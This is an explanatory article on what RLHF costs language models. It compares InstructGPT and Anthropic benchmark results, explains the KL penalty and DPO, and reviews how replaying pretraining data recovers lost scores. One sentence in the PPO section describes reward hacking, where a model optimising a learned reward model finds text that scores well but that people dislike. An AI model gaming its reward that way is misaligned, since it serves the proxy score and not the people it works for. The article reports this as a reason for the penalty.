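# What human-feedback training costs a language model: benchmark scores, calibration and output diversity

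## What is human-feedback training, and what counts as a cost of it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a language model that merely continues text into one that does what its user asks. People compare answers that the model has written, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to write answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train its InstructGPT models in 2022, and most chatbots since have been trained with some version of it. It makes models far more useful, but researchers have also measured side effects, including lower scores on some academic tests, confidence that no longer matches accuracy, and answers that are too similar to one another.

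### From base model to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters until these probabilities fit an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which has no particular tendency to answer questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more requests for stories. They picked the prompt to illustrate this behaviour, but the behaviour is to be expected because writing prompts on the web often appear in lists.

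Post-training covers all the training that comes after pretraining. InstructGPT's post-training had three steps, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors made up the rest. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The objective in SFT is still next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but on different text.

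Next came the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that the models had written. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. The reward model $r_\theta$ takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

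$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference between two scores thus amounts to a prediction about people. If two answers score the same, the reward model gives even odds on which one a labeller will prefer; if one scores two points higher, it gives that answer about an 88% chance.

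Reward models predict human preferences only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose judgements were not in the training data with 69.6% accuracy. The language model can also pick up raters' habits. InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and its developers suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility.

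In the last step the SFT model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human reads these answers during training. Since the reward model is only an approximation, a model that maximises its score without restraint will sooner or later find text that scores well and that people would dislike. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In its general form, training maximises

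$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model. If an answer is twice as probable under $\pi$ as under the reference, the penalty reduces its reward by $\beta\log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one lets it move further away to increase the reward. In InstructGPT the reference was the SFT model, so the penalty did not undo the changes SFT had already made.

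The InstructGPT paper also describes a variant, PPO-ptx, which adds a term for the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text to the training objective. In that paper, "InstructGPT" refers to the PPO-ptx models unless otherwise noted.

PPO is awkward to run, because it needs a separate reward model and a constant supply of freshly sampled answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that avoids both. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution,

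$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

One can turn this around and write the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so that extra quantity cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

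$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Training then uses a fixed set of preference pairs, much as SFT uses a fixed set of demonstrations. Neither method depends on who supplied the preferences. Many recent studies use preferences from another AI model, so their results are more direct evidence about preference training in general than about human feedback.

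Verifiable-reward RL replaces the learned reward with a program that checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution. It uses no human preferences, so a loss that appears after this training is not in itself evidence about human feedback, even if the developer used both methods on the same model.

### The three costs

After preference training, a model may score lower on benchmarks, for example by answering fewer reading-comprehension questions correctly than before. Its calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, can also get worse, so that it assigns 95% confidence to each answer in a batch but gets only 75% of them right. Its outputs can become less diverse, so that ten separate requests for a joke all produce the same one.

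A model can lose calibration or output diversity without losing accuracy. The overconfident model would be perfectly calibrated if it gave the same answers with 75% confidence, so its accuracy need not have changed. The repeated joke may be a good one, and a rater who sees one answer at a time will find nothing wrong with it. The loss of diversity shows only when someone compares many answers. A benchmark that scores one answer per question can miss both problems.

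### Where "alignment tax" comes from

Researchers often call such costs an "alignment tax", where "alignment" means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The idea is older than the name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described it without using the word "tax" in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page now hosted on the Alignment Forum. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates the page to February 2017. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broadly human-level abilities or better. Yudkowsky imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one careful and one taking every shortcut. He claimed that the careful one would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He drew comparisons with space probes, hospital equipment and NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount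 per line.

According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, the term comes from an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF and who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. By that November, Shah (2019) was defining it for newsletter readers as "extra technical cost for safety" in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*. The meaning is still about that broad. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry includes developer time, extra compute and decreased performance, all relative to an unaligned alternative.

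Measurements in language models followed in December 2021 with *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They tested models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters with and without a long prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. This was a mild intervention and involved no reinforcement learning. On two Python programming tests, the prompt made the smaller models noticeably worse but improved the 13-billion and 52-billion models, which is presumably why the section is headed "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss that did not depend much on model size. They warned that more intensive interventions might still reduce performance.

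Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to RLHF three months later, when they found that PPO lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public benchmarks. They argued that a tax matters because it gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but unaligned. Within about five years, the idea had moved from delays in a hypothetical superintelligence project to lost points on a reading test. Both meanings are still in use, so people arguing about whether the alignment tax is large can easily mean different things by it.

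In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the two leads of the InstructGPT team, separated performance taxes (the aligned model does worse at something), development taxes (researcher time, computing and payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes. He also proposed measuring performance taxes by the extra computation the aligned model needs at the time of use to regain the old performance, which is a better unit than benchmark points. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. By the same rule, writing four answers on a tenth of tasks should be a 30% tax, since three of the four are extra; Leike's post gives 40%, apparently by mistake. A tax can also be negative, when alignment training raises a score.

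### Performance and training competitiveness

A cost matters commercially only if it puts the aligned system at a disadvantage. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguished whether a system performs as well as its rivals, costs as little to build and run, and can be ready as soon. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divided competitiveness slightly differently, using two terms that are more useful here.

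In Hubinger's terms, a proposal for building advanced AI has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over other teams could use its training procedure without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished product would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Hubinger was assessing proposals for future systems, so his test of performance is whether a system could do those jobs at all. For a present-day chatbot, the natural test is the narrower one of whether it does its tasks as well as the unaligned model that the same developer could have built instead.

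All three measured costs reduce performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness depends on how much labeling, computing and delay the training involves, and InstructGPT needed little computing. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT of the largest model and 60 for PPO-ptx, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a quadrillion operations a second.) These figures leave out most of the human effort. Leike made what he called a "pretty rough" guess that the whole development cost was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's. He estimated the delay at about nine months for the first pipeline, and three once the team could reuse its code and data.

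### Why the baseline decides the answer

Suppose a base model scores 70 on a benchmark, the SFT model built from it scores 64, and the model after preference training scores 65. The final model is five points below the base model but one point above the SFT model. Attributing the five-point loss to RLHF is a common mistake. A comparison with the base model includes the effects of SFT, so only a comparison with the SFT model isolates the effect of preference training.

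SFT itself probably changes a model's probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues ran it for 16 passes over the demonstrations because the extra passes improved both the reward-model score and human ratings, although the fit to held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass. The SFT model therefore gave less probability to good answers it had not seen than it would have if they had stopped early. This happened before any training against a reward model, so a study that compares only the base model with the final one cannot separate this damage from whatever PPO added.

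The measured benefits also depend on the baseline. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The figure was 71% when GPT-3 had a well-chosen prompt with a few examples, and 73% against the SFT model of that size. The InstructGPT paper reports benchmark losses relative to GPT-3, so those losses may come partly from SFT, while the 73% reflects the gain from preference training alone. Test format can matter as much as the choice of model. Askell and colleagues found that small formatting choices on Lambada shifted scores much more than their alignment prompt did.

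The right baseline depends on the question. The SFT model is the right one for finding the mechanism or deciding which training stage to repair. For judging competitiveness, a better baseline is the best assistant a developer could make from the same base model without preference training, perhaps using SFT alone or SFT followed by RL on verifiable rewards. Leike defines the performance tax against the unaligned pretrained model, but he also notes that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, so a base model is a weak competitor.

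## Which benchmark scores fell in the first human-feedback models, and by how much?

After human-feedback training, the largest InstructGPT model lost about a quarter of its score on one reading-comprehension test and a third of its score on French–English translation. Other scores barely changed, and a few rose. Ouyang and colleagues published results for GPT-3, SFT and PPO models at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters), so we can see how scores changed at each training stage. The PPO models discussed here had no pretraining text mixed into their reinforcement learning. PPO-ptx added that text, which reduced the losses.

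### What the tests ask

Three of the tests measure reading comprehension. In SQuADv2 the model gets a paragraph and a question, and is told to answer "Not in background" if the paragraph does not contain the answer. DROP questions need some arithmetic or comparison. For example, one passage lists the percentages of a city's population in five age groups, and the question is which group is the second largest. In QuAC the model answers a series of questions about one passage.

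All three use an F1 score, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the expected one. If $P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the expected answer, and $R$ is the share of the expected words that appear in the model's answer, then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

usually multiplied by 100. A model that answers "25 to 44" scores 100. If it writes "The second-largest group was 25 to 44", $R$ is still 1 but $P$ is only 3/7, and the score drops to 60, although the answer is just as correct.

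In the translation test, the model translates 1,500 French sentences into English. The BLEU score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the model's words and short phrases match those in a reference translation, so it depends on wording as well as meaning. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a short description. In RTE, it decides whether a passage supports a conclusion, and in SST, it decides whether a snippet of a film review is positive or negative. In WSC, it decides what a pronoun refers to, such as "she" in "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry".

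A zero-shot prompt contains only the instructions and the question. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples, between two and fifteen of them depending on the test. Ouyang and colleagues ran every test both ways, with these results for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Test | GPT-3, zero-shot | SFT, zero-shot | PPO, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | SFT, few-shot | PPO, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
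| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 |
| QuAC (F1) | 42.55 | 45.22 | 34.52 | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 |
| French–English (BLEU) | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| WSC (%) | 74.0 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 |
| SST (%) | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
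| RTE (%) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 |

### Losses and gains in InstructGPT

With examples in the prompt, the PPO model scored below GPT-3 by 17.8 points on SQuADv2, 13.4 on translation, 9.4 on QuAC and 7.5 on DROP. It scored only 3.2 points lower on HellaSwag, but that drop is unlikely to be noise because it amounts to about 320 of the test's 10,042 questions.

The smallest tests, WSC and RTE, are less reliable, and it's hard to conclude much from either result. WSC has 104 questions, so its 14-point few-shot loss amounts to 15 questions. RTE has 277, so its rise from 61.4% to 71.1% amounts to 27. In the 6-billion-parameter model, few-shot RTE accuracy instead fell from 68.2% for GPT-3 to 58.5% after PPO.

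The clearest gain was on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. With six sample questions and answers in the prompt, GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the SFT model and 75.2% for the PPO model. SFT raised the share of true answers from 28.4% to 51.5%, but nearly half of the SFT model's true answers were uninformative. Language models trained as judges scored these answers. The difference was smaller in human ratings, where InstructGPT (the PPO-ptx version) gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

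Summaries improved too. The score rose from 0.196 to 0.227 on ROUGE-L, which is another measure of overlap with a reference text. (The paper prints identical figures for summaries of news articles and of Reddit posts, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.)

### How much of the loss came before reinforcement learning?

Whether SFT or PPO caused most of the loss seems to depend on the benchmark. On zero-shot DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.53, the SFT model 15.79 and the PPO model 13.08, so SFT seems to account for about four-fifths of the loss. On zero-shot translation, the score fell by 2 points at the SFT stage and by nearly 13 more after PPO.

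The DROP result depends heavily on the prompt. With four solved examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3, so it could evidently still do the reading and arithmetic. The scores don't establish why the prompt matters so much, but the most likely explanation is that SFT changed how the model words an answer when the prompt doesn't show the expected form. The test also cut off every answer at the first line break, so an answer that opened with a line of preamble would have scored close to zero.

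Wording explains less of the losses after PPO. The PPO model lost 7.5 points on DROP and 17.8 on SQuADv2 even when it had examples to copy. It may have become worse at following the examples' format or worse at reading comprehension. F1 scores cannot distinguish between the two, so someone would have to grade the answers for correctness regardless of wording.

The subtraction is also unreliable because PPO did not start from the SFT model in the table. That model was trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, whereas PPO started from a separate model trained on them for only two, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues do not give benchmark scores for the 175-billion-parameter version of this starting model, but it presumably changed less from GPT-3. If so, the subtraction overstates how far scores had fallen before PPO began.

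A longer training run supports this. Ouyang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx models for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual number, and tracked their scores on DROP and SQuADv2. Both scores started above GPT-3's and drifted slightly below. The SFT baseline of the same size, by contrast, scored 12 points below GPT-3 on few-shot SQuADv2 and 15 points below on zero-shot SQuADv2. So at that size, the SFT that came before PPO probably did little harm on these two tests, and the loss probably came during reinforcement learning. If the largest model behaved the same way, the SFT column understates reinforcement learning's share of the loss wherever the SFT baseline lost points.

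### Anthropic's larger models mostly gained

Anthropic found something quite different. The long prompt that Askell and colleagues had tested, which improved coding only in their two largest models, takes up space and computing on every request. They therefore also developed context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. If $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ the prompt and $X$ some other text, training minimises

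$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

so that the new model $p_\theta$ gives, without the prompt, roughly the probabilities that the old one gave with it. This too caused a small loss on Lambada, the last-word test.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, started RLHF from context-distilled models. Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two replies at each turn, picking the more helpful one when they were seeking help and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The team then trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and compared them with the plain language models on seven tests: Lambada, HellaSwag, three sets of school science questions (OpenBookQA and two versions of ARC), MMLU (multiple-choice questions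 in 57 academic and professional subjects) and TriviaQA (factual questions without answer options).

The small models lost accuracy after RLHF, which Bai and colleagues call "severe 'alignment taxes'". The 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on average in the zero-shot tests and stayed about level in the few-shot ones. TriviaQA was the only test on which RLHF did not help the larger models. Bai and colleagues put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters, and their answer to whether RLHF compromises the capabilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no". They published the scores as graphs without printed values, which show the direction of the changes but not their exact size.

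RLHF also made small models worse and large ones better at programming. The researchers started with models already fine-tuned on Python, trained them on feedback that contained hardly any code, and tested them on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. The RLHF version of the 52-billion-parameter model still beat the original when both had up to 100 attempts at each problem. The gain was modest, though, and prompting the original code model with a couple of examples did slightly better. RLHF may therefore have made an existing skill easier to use without adding to it.

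The experimental design may also partly explain the contrast between small and large models. Almost all the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model was trained on few replies like those of a small model, and small models were harder to train stably. Several of the multiple-choice tests also listed the answer options in the prompt, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

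### Why the two laboratories disagree

Model size alone cannot explain the difference, because OpenAI's largest model lost the most. Few-shot scores on SQuADv2 fell by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. Scores on DROP, QuAC, translation and HellaSwag also fell most at 175 billion. After PPO, the 175-billion-parameter model scored below the 6-billion-parameter one on SQuADv2, QuAC and translation.

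OpenAI may have trained its largest model less well. It used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model at every size, whereas Anthropic trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones were more robust to optimisation. Computing limits also meant that OpenAI tried only two learning rates for the 175-billion PPO model. Either limitation could have hidden a benefit of scale. OpenAI's KL penalty was twenty times stronger than Anthropic's (a weight of 0.02 against 0.001), so a weaker penalty does not explain OpenAI's result.

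The prompt format accounts for some of Anthropic's result. Without examples, a plain language model has to infer that it should answer a question, and RLHF trains it to do that. Examples in the prompt also show the model that it should answer, which would explain why RLHF's advantage disappeared in the few-shot tests. The prompt format doesn't explain OpenAI's losses, because the 175-billion-parameter PPO model lost more in the zero-shot format than in the few-shot one on SQuADv2, DROP, translation and HellaSwag.

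The SFT stage is a more likely cause of part of the difference. Anthropic didn't train its models to imitate human demonstrations. It used context distillation instead, and half the text for that came from pretraining data. On HellaSwag, which both laboratories used, OpenAI's SFT baseline scored 5.0 points below GPT-3 in the few-shot format and the PPO model only 3.2 below, so imitating demonstrations could plausibly have caused the whole loss on that test. Imitation is a poor explanation for the losses on SQuADv2 and translation, where PPO left the few-shot scores 14 and 8.5 points below the SFT baseline.

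The choice of tests is probably the main reason the results differ. HellaSwag, SST and RTE compare the probabilities that a model gives to fixed options, and PPO changed few-shot scores on them by −3.2, 0 and +9.7 points. In SQuADv2, DROP, QuAC, WSC and translation, the model writes its own answer, and scores fell by 7.5 to 17.8 points. Anthropic's tests were mostly multiple-choice, with no translation and no reading comprehension of the SQuADv2 kind. TriviaQA, the only test on which Anthropic's large models did not improve, has no options to choose from. Lambada has none either, but its answer is a single word that continues the text.

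The PPO model improved on TruthfulQA and on summaries, so scores did not fall on every test that requires a written answer. The large losses were mostly on tests that require a particular short phrase or a translation close to a reference, while OpenAI's labellers rewarded helpful replies to customers' requests, most of which called for open-ended writing. Anthropic might well have found losses too if it had run SQuADv2 and translation on its 52-billion-parameter model.

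### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the RLHF model on multiple-choice questions from professional and academic exams. The two did equally well on average. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF does not significantly affect it.

GPT-4's exam averages are good evidence that the overall loss on multiple-choice questions was close to zero, although equal averages can hide losses on some exams and gains on others. They are much weaker evidence about the tests on which InstructGPT did badly. OpenAI reports GPT-4's scores on standard benchmarks, including an F1 of 80.9 on DROP, only for the base model. It also withheld the model's size and training details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exam scores did not fall because the model was large, because the questions were multiple-choice,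 or because OpenAI had again mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

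## How does mixing in pretraining data reverse the losses, and how completely?

To counter these losses, OpenAI kept training the model on pretraining text while it learned from the reward model. In the 175-billion-parameter model, this recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of the losses on DROP and translation when the prompt contained solved examples. Without examples, it usually recovered less, and very little on DROP. Researchers use the term "replay" for mixing data from an earlier stage of training into a later one.

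### The objective and one training step

PPO-ptx maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi}}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big].$$

The bracket on the left is the ordinary PPO objective, with the SFT model as the reference. In the last term, $x$ is a passage of pretraining text, with no prompt and no reward. Its log-probability, $\log\pi(x)$, is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this term is the original pretraining objective weighted by $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives plain PPO.

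In each iteration the model answers 512 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program splits them at random into eight minibatches of 64. For each minibatch it computes the PPO gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to improve the left-hand part (with $\beta=0.02$). It then computes the gradient that would make a sample of pretraining text more likely, multiplies it by $\gamma=27.8$, adds it to the PPO gradient, and uses the sum to update the parameters. The two gradients differ in scale to begin with, so a $\gamma$ of 27.8 doesn't mean that pretraining text counted 28 times as much as reward.

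Ouyang and colleagues used eight times as many pretraining examples as answers, or 512 per minibatch and about two million over a full run. With only four times as many, the model's fit to pretraining text often got worse during training. A ratio of 32 gave better human ratings in preliminary tests but made training take several times longer. The ratio of eight doubled the training time, which was acceptable because RLHF used so little compute compared with pretraining.

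Replay apparently has to happen during reinforcement learning, since the 10% of pretraining text in the SFT before PPO did not prevent the losses.

### How much of the loss came back

The share of a loss that PPO-ptx recovered is its gain over PPO divided by the gap between GPT-3 and PPO. For few-shot DROP that is $(33.34-27.78)/(35.27-27.78)$, or 74%. A share above 100% means that PPO-ptx beat GPT-3. At 175 billion parameters:

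| Test | PPO-ptx, few-shot | Share of loss recovered | PPO-ptx, zero-shot | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.93 | 101% | 59.85 | 78% |
| DROP (F1) | 33.34 | 74% | 15.23 | 15% |
| QuAC (F1) | 46.99 | 117% | 41.60 | 88% |
| French–English (BLEU) | 36.76 | 76% | 34.28 | 69% |
| HellaSwag (%) | 82.0 | 191% | 80.7 | 168% |
| WSC (%) | 78.8 | 93% | 73.1 | 84% |

Mixing in pretraining data failed most clearly on zero-shot DROP, where PPO-ptx stayed 12 points below GPT-3, close to the SFT baseline. So it did not recover the part of the loss that probably came from a change in wording.

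The smaller models show the same split more sharply. At 6 billion parameters, PPO lowered few-shot SQuADv2 from 62.33 to 52.34, and PPO-ptx brought it back to 63.78. Zero-shot, PPO lowered the score from 58.66 to 47.42, and PPO-ptx left it at 47.23. Two prompt formats can't prove why, but a natural explanation is that a prompt with several solved examples resembles a web document with a pattern to continue, and replaying pretraining data trains that skill. A bare instruction looks more like a customer's request, where the reward has shaped the model's behaviour.

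The probabilities that the model gives to sentences fit this explanation. Winogender contains 120 pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as a mechanic who says that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. Ouyang and colleagues converted the model's probabilities for the two versions into an entropy in bits, where 1 means no preference. With no instruction in the prompt, GPT-3 averaged 0.735, PPO 0.618 and PPO-ptx 0.737. For a single pair, 0.618 corresponds to odds of about 85 to 15, and 0.737 to about 79 to 21. On CrowS-Pairs, a similar set of 1,508 pairs, the three models scored 0.410, 0.326 and 0.413 respectively. But when the prompt began with a request for a polite and unbiased completion, PPO-ptx scored 0.243 on CrowS-Pairs, further below GPT-3 (0.362) than plain PPO was (0.270). The results suggest that replay can undo some of the sharpening of a model's probabilities,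 at least on text that contains no instruction. Neither test measures calibration, since neither sentence in a pair is the correct one.

### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

Raising $\beta$ would be simpler than mixing in pretraining data, because it needs no such data. Ouyang and colleagues compared the two methods on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, using SQuADv2 and DROP, and reported that a $\gamma$ of 20 or more recovered the losses on both tests. They were presumably describing results with few-shot prompts, because the final model of that size still scored 6.5 points below GPT-3 on zero-shot SQuADv2.

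They then set $\gamma$ to zero and raised $\beta$ in steps to 2.0, a hundred times the default. The reference model in these runs was GPT-3, so the penalty pulled the model directly towards the base model whose scores they wanted to recover. The scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply.

The likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to assistant prompts, of which the training set had about 31,000. A model can stay close to GPT-3 on those and still change on a French sentence or a reading passage, because the same parameters produce all of its behaviour. The replay term acts directly on pretraining text. Maximising $\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(x)]$ is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of pretraining text to the model. Both terms therefore restrain drift, but they apply to different text and measure the divergence in opposite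 directions. The sweep cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Computing a KL penalty on pretraining passages would be a good way to test them separately.

Alibaba had more success with the penalty. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on the company's first Qwen models, says the KL penalty was enough to counteract the alignment tax on common-sense and reading-comprehension tests, though not on code or mathematics. The report makes this claim only for one specific reward model. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, got a result closer to OpenAI's. In their PPO experiments, a larger penalty prevented only part of the forgetting.

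*RL's Razor* (2025) seems to suggest otherwise. It reports that KL divergence from the base model predicts how much a model forgets, whether it is trained with SFT or RL. But the curve relating the two comes from a toy task with images of handwritten digits and no human feedback. Even if divergence predicts forgetting well across training methods, penalising it on one set of prompts may not prevent forgetting elsewhere.

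### The price of replay

Reward on held-out prompts falls as $\gamma$ rises, because part of each update goes to the pretraining objective. Human ratings, however, did not depend on the exact value of $\gamma$. Labellers liked PPO-ptx about as much as PPO, though they liked it slightly less for the larger models on prompts from GPT-3's customers.

The loss of truthfulness is more worrying. On TruthfulQA, with six sample questions in the prompt and an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 58.8% for PPO to 31.5% for PPO-ptx. GPT-3 scored 24.2%, so mixing in pretraining data erased about four-fifths of PPO's gain. The effect evidently depends a great deal on the prompt, and also on model size. With the sample questions alone, the share fell only from 75.2% to 68.9%, and with the instruction alone it rose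 from 38.2% to 49.4%. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the share with the sample questions alone fell from 52.4% to 28.5%, compared with 19.3% for GPT-3.

Mixing in pretraining data lost some of PPO's gain on TruthfulQA, but part of that gain may never have been real. The InstructGPT paper's acknowledgements mention that TruthfulQA's automatic scores overstated the improvement from PPO. Some loss would still be expected, because pretraining text is full of the misconceptions that the benchmark tests for.

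Ouyang and colleagues warned that replay could make unwanted behaviour more likely if the pretraining data contains it, and they suggested filtering out toxic text first. Their toxicity scores show little sign of the problem at 175 billion parameters. Without any instruction, PPO averaged 0.228, PPO-ptx 0.234 and GPT-3 0.231.

### Replay since InstructGPT

The Qwen developers adopted the method in 2023, calling it "pretrained gradient", and their advice matches OpenAI's experience. The *Qwen Technical Report* recommends using far more pretraining data than PPO data. It warns that a coefficient that is too large interferes with learning from the reward model, while one that is too small barely reduces the alignment tax.

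Lin and colleagues tested replay on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with public pretraining data. They fine-tuned it on conversations, then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data using rejection sampling, in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model learns to imitate it. They measured losses against the fine-tuned model to isolate the effect of the preference stage. They compared replay, using up to four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data, with averaging the weights of the models from before and after RLHF. Replay did better on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation.

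They attribute this to limited coverage. The replayed text came to 400 million tokens out of 1.2 trillion, or about 0.03%, and some abilities may hardly appear in so small a sample. The amount of replay may also have been too low. Their highest ratio was four, the same ratio at which OpenAI saw the fit to pretraining text get worse, although the two training methods differ too much for a strict comparison.

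Research on forgetting in 2025 and 2026 mostly supports mixing in pretraining data, but in settings without human preferences. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models, though some remains because the model's capacity is limited. In *EvoLM* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model was pretrained on a further 50 billion tokens, either all mathematics or including 8 billion tokens of general web text. The model trained on the mixture kept higher general accuracy and also scored higher on a school mathematics test, 21.01% against 19.27%.

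That second result is surprising, because the model saw less mathematics. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, studied the effect in models with 150 million parameters, holding total training steps fixed and varying the share of web text in the fine-tuning stage. To match the best mixture, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed between 1.09 and 1.87 times as much target data, depending on the subject. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to navigate websites, and replaying general instruction data improved its accuracy by up to 4.5%. If this carried over to preference training, replay would not have to lower reward, but in OpenAI's sweep reward fell as $\gamma$ rose.

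Replay is more common at some training stages than others. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, in a discussion of adapting models to new subject areas. Kotha and Liang say that developers rarely use it in supervised fine-tuning, because they don't expect it to help with the target task.

Some researchers are trying to do without old data. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the lower forgetting of RL to training on text the model has just written. That work used verifiable rewards. InstructGPT's PPO also trained on the model's own answers and still lost points, so such data is not enough protection when the reward comes from a learned model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead constrains each update. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on some reference text, a small parameter change $\delta$ alters that loss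 by about $g\cdot\delta$, so a change at right angles to $g$ barely affects the loss.

Developers who still use replay have often changed what they replay. Pretraining data is usually enormous and often secret, so developers who build on another company's model often can't use it. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Jupiter-N's developers mixed in part of Nemotron's published post-training data and text generated by the unmodified Nemotron. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) adds a term consisting of supervised examples for particular tasks, to preserve the abilities of the SFT model rather than those of the base model.

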